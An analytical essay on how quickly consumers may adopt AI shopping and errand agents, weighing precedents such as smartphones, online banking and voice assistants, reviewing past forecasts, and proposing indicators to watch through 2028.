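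The research firm Forrester expects delegation to take time. Its report *The State Of GenAI And Consumers For 2026* finds that over 40% of people who have used generative AI have asked it for advice or recommendations, but only a minority delegate tasks to agents. Forrester thinks the pace will depend on people's worries about trust, control and technical safeguards. It made that forecast before Muse and dots existed, when consumers had few agents to choose from.

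Forrester also expects people to use AI inside everyday apps without noticing it, much as they switch on a light without thinking about electricity. The autumn earnings calls give this some support. *Uber, DoorDash et Airbnb affirment que presque personne n'utilise les agents d'IA* reports that outside agents placed hardly any orders, but that agents inside the companies' own apps and customer service proved very useful. However, the companies were praising their own tools, and their evidence is less precise than Uber's count of outside orders.

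More than one of these expectations can be true at once. Someone could use an agent at work, ask a chatbot for advice at home, and have a supermarket's app fill their basket in the background.

### Smartphones, online banking and voice assistants

Eight years after the first iPhone, 68% of American consumers used a smartphone as their main phone. Three years after ChatGPT's launch, 38% of American online adults had used generative AI. Forrester concludes that generative AI will grow much faster than smartphones did, but it is comparing people who used a smartphone as their main phone with people who had used generative AI at least once.

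People also adopted smartphones much faster than they began shopping on them. According to Adobe, phones first accounted for more than half of American online holiday spending in 2023, 16 years after the iPhone's launch. Shoppers had phones and internet connections, but for years many preferred to pay on a larger screen.

Online banking is a closer match for agents because it also required people to trust software with their money. Wells Fargo put customers' accounts on the web in 1995. Pew Research Center found that about a quarter of American adults banked online in late 2004, and 51% in 2013. Adoption took that long partly because the internet was still spreading, which won't delay the adoption of agents.

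Banking on a phone then spread much faster. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, found that the share of households with a bank account that mainly used mobile banking rose from about 15% in 2017 to 48% in 2023. Most of these households already had the phone, the account and some experience of banking online, so they only had to change how they banked.

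Voice assistants spread quickly too, but few people shopped with them. Pew found that 46% of American adults used one in 2017, mostly on their phones. The Information reported in 2018 that about 2% of people with an Alexa device had bought anything by voice that year, and about 90% of those buyers hadn't done it again.

| Precedent | Time since launch | Adoption in the United States |
|---|---|---|
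| Smartphone as main phone | 8 years | 68% of consumers |
| Most online holiday spending by phone | 16 years | 51% of spending |
| Online banking | 9 years | 25% of adults |
| Online banking | 18 years | 51% of adults |
| Voice assistants, counted from Siri | 6 years | 46% of adults |
| Buying by voice with Alexa | 4 years | 2% of device owners |

Smartphones and voice assistants both suggest that Zuckerberg could be right about how many people will have an agent but still be disappointed by how much they buy through it. Voice assistants are the stronger reason to expect that people will mostly ask agents for advice. Alexa's users asked for music and the weather, but a speaker couldn't easily show them three kettles side by side. Agents can show products this way and are far more capable, so the failure of voice shopping is only moderate evidence about how much people will buy through them.

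Mobile banking suggests agents could spread faster inside apps people already use. In-app assistants can also reach people who would never look for an agent.

The history of smartphones only partly supports the idea that agents will spread from work to homes. BlackBerry's phones caught on with office workers first, but most households waited for phones designed for consumers. A good office agent may therefore do little to create demand for a household one.

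Webster (2026) thinks habits can form faster than this. *The Battle for AI Isn't About Models* argues that people are coming to rely on AI as they came to rely on Amazon, which became the world's largest online retailer within four to five years. But although Amazon had won the loyalty of most of its early customers by 2000, online sales still made up only about 1% of American retail that year.

### Forecasts that have come due

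In February 2024 the research firm Gartner predicted that traditional search engine volume would fall 25% by 2026 as people turned to chatbots and other virtual agents. That prediction looks wrong, at least for Google. Rijo reports that clicks on Google's ads rose 8% in the third quarter of 2026, which would be surprising if a quarter of searches had disappeared. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Google can raise clicks by showing more ads per search. Gartner could also argue that a search answered by Google's AI is no longer "traditional".

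Predictions that 2025 would be the year of agents were more accurate for work than for consumer use. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said in January 2025 that ChatGPT would move that year from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you". OpenAI released a product that did this, ChatGPT agent, but it lost at least three-quarters of its weekly users within months. Altman predicted more cautiously that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year, and coding agents made that at least partly true.

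Voice shopping was one of the clearest forecasting misses. In 2018, OC&C Strategy Consultants forecast that it would grow from $2 billion to $40 billion a year in the United States and Britain by 2022. In late 2022, Amazon was laying off staff who worked on Alexa, its voice assistant.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario written that April, got early consumer agents about right. It described agents that companies would advertise as personal assistants, able to order a burrito on DoorDash, and correctly predicted that they would struggle to win widespread use in mid-2025.

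The same scenario overestimated the speed of technical progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and later revised the figure to about 75%. They found that most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule.

Other adoption forecasts have been too low or about right. Forrester expected ChatGPT to pass a billion weekly users in 2026, and it did. These examples are too few to give a reliable error rate, but the least accurate predictions assumed that people who liked asking a machine for things would soon let it buy for them.

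### Who forecasts a boom in agent shopping?

In 2025, several firms published large forecasts for 2030. Morgan Stanley and Bain estimated how much Americans would spend through shopping agents, while McKinsey estimated the revenue that agents would "orchestrate".

| Forecaster | Forecast for 2030 | What the firm sells |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | $190–385bn in the US, or 10–20% of online retail | Investment banking and research |
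| Bain | $300–500bn in the US, or 15–25% of online retail | Advice to retailers and investors |
| McKinsey | Up to $1tn in the US, $3–5tn worldwide | Advice to retailers, banks and technology firms |

The percentages from Morgan Stanley and Bain both imply American online sales of roughly $2 trillion in 2030. McKinsey's $1 trillion would be half of that, so it probably includes many purchases where an agent helps but a person places the order. McKinsey's worldwide range includes the $3.3 trillion in sales that agents would have to broker to earn $100 billion at a 3% commission. But a company can't count on earning a commission when its agent only helps someone choose.

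All three firms profit when clients worry about missing a big change. PYMNTS and Forrester also sell research on it, and payment companies such as Visa sell the systems that agents would use. Consultants have little to gain from telling retailers to wait five years, though that doesn't make the forecasts wrong.

It is unclear how much consumers already delegate to agents. *Four Uber Rides Out of 320 Million* (AI Founders, 2026) cites an October study in which agents completed 1.52% of American online orders, with groceries leading and expensive purchases lagging. That is nearly 10,000 times the rate Uber reported for rides. Groceries suit agents better than rides do, but that can hardly explain the whole gap.

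By a rough estimate, 1.52% seems high for outside agents. If Americans spend $1.3 trillion a year online at an average of $100 an order, they place 250 million orders a week, and 1.52% of those is 3.8 million. To account for all of them, the 10 million people who had set up Muse by late October would each have to order through it about every two and a half weeks. Some of the orders would come through other agents, but many people who set up Muse probably rarely use it. The study may also count in-app assistants or repeat orders.

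If agents account for 1.52% of orders, their share has to grow by 60% a year to reach 10%, the bottom of Morgan Stanley's range, in late 2030. That makes the forecasts ambitious but believable. If the true figure is 0.1%, the share has to more than triple every year, which makes the forecasts much harder to believe.

### Would much better AI speed things up?

Two analyses published on 10 November 2026 seem to point in opposite directions. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than progress in capabilities will. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, brought its forecasts forward.

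In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say they now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They base this mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because AI is helping. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, so the forecast depends heavily on a very uncertain number.

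Kapoor and colleagues don't dispute that capabilities will improve quickly. They give the example of medicine, where AI might design drugs much faster but patients would still wait years for clinical trials. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI has its effects when people build improved methods into products and those products spread. They cited estimates that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

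In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*. On household errands, though, both sides could be right for several years, because AI could do brilliant research in a data centre without persuading consumers to connect their bank accounts.

A person delegates an errand to an agent only if several conditions are met, and the agent's ability to do it is just one of them. The percentages below are invented, and each is a share of the people who remain after the step above it.

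| In a given month | Today's agent | More reliable agent | More reliable and more trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can easily get an agent | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Will connect their accounts | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Have an errand they want to delegate | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Deal with a company that admits agents | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Get the job done properly | 60% | 95% | 95% |
| *Complete a delegated errand* | *2.2%* | *3.4%* | *8.6%* |

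Better reliability alone raises successful use by about half. If people respond by also sharing more accounts and delegating more kinds of errands, successful use nearly quadruples. Whether faster AI progress speeds up adoption therefore depends mostly on how quickly people notice that agents have improved and start to share and delegate more.

Consumers are likely to notice an improvement soonest when it makes a valuable task worth delegating for the first time. In the earlier example, delegating the two-hour insurance comparison loses the user about $7 on average when the agent fails 52% of the time, but gains nearly $40 when it fails 10% of the time. Booking a ride takes only 50 seconds, so no improvement could make delegating it worth that much.

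An agent reliable enough to need almost no checking would help even more, but people would need to see many good results before they knew they could stop checking. A company could shorten that process by promising to reimburse customers for its agent's mistakes, which it can afford only if mistakes are rare.

Companies can also remove some obstacles quickly. Oreskovic noted in *OpenAI fights Muse with Dots* (2026) that dots weren't available in Britain or the European Economic Area at launch, possibly because of strict privacy laws. OpenAI made them available in both about nine weeks later. Muse is now available in Britain too, according to The Media Leader's *Will Muse and Dots change shopping as we know it?* (2026). Meta could go further and offer Muse to every WhatsApp user, though it would reach them long before it earned their trust.

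Employers can adopt a new agent faster than households once it proves useful. One manager can choose it, connect it to the company's systems and train a thousand people to use it. Households each have to decide separately, and many will wait to hear how it went for somebody they know.

Progress in AI research may also be a poor guide to how well AI handles errands. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. Choosing a nanny is an open-ended task. If AI does beat top experts at virtually everything by 2028, that gap will have closed, and the precedents of phones and banking may stop being useful. If the economy no longer needed most office workers, people's incomes and free time would change, and so would their reasons for delegating tasks.

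### What to watch until the end of 2028

If "billions" in Zuckerberg's forecast means two billion people by July 2031, steady growth from Muse's 10 million would mean doubling about every seven and a half months. That would bring the total to nearly 40 million people by the end of 2027 and about 110 million by the end of 2028. New products often grow faster at first, so falling short of those numbers would make his forecast less likely.

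If Morgan Stanley's lower figure is right, agents should account for about 4% of American online orders by the end of 2028, up from 1.52%. The other thresholds below are rough judgements.

| Indicator | Late 2026 | Threshold | What crossing it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who have set up a consumer agent | Over 10m for Muse alone | 110m by end of 2028 | Agents are on course to reach billions |
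| New users who still use their agent weekly after three months | No good figure | 50% by end of 2027 | Agents are becoming a habit |
| Outside agents' share of American online orders | Disputed, perhaps 1.5% | 4% by end of 2028 | The shopping forecasts are on track |
| Consumers who trust an agent to buy without approval | 10% | 25% by end of 2028 | People are ready to give agents more authority |
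| Codex's weekly users compared with Muse's | 8m in July; Muse unknown | Codex still ahead at end of 2027 | Agents are spreading at work first |
| Share of a large shop's orders that its in-app assistant fills | No good figure | 20% by end of 2028, with outside agents under 1% | Agents are spreading inside existing apps |
| Best pass rate on a strict test of everyday tasks | 66% | 90% by end of 2027 | Reliability is no longer the main obstacle |

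The number of people who set up an agent is the weakest of these indicators, because Meta can raise it by adding a button to WhatsApp. Retention is better, though only the AI companies can measure it properly. If most new users keep delegating for three months, and delegate more than price alerts, agents are probably useful enough to spread without much advertising.

If outside agents still place under 1% of online orders at the end of 2028, and most people who try one stop using it, delegation will probably remain a minority habit for some time. Chatbot use could still be growing quickly, as it was in 2026.

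The last row helps test the disagreement between Kapoor and colleagues and people who expect capability to overcome obstacles. If the best agents pass 90% of everyday tasks by the end of 2027 but their share of orders is still tiny a year later, even at shops that admit them, human habits will be the most likely explanation. If agents' orders instead rise tenfold in that year, poor reliability was probably what held people back.
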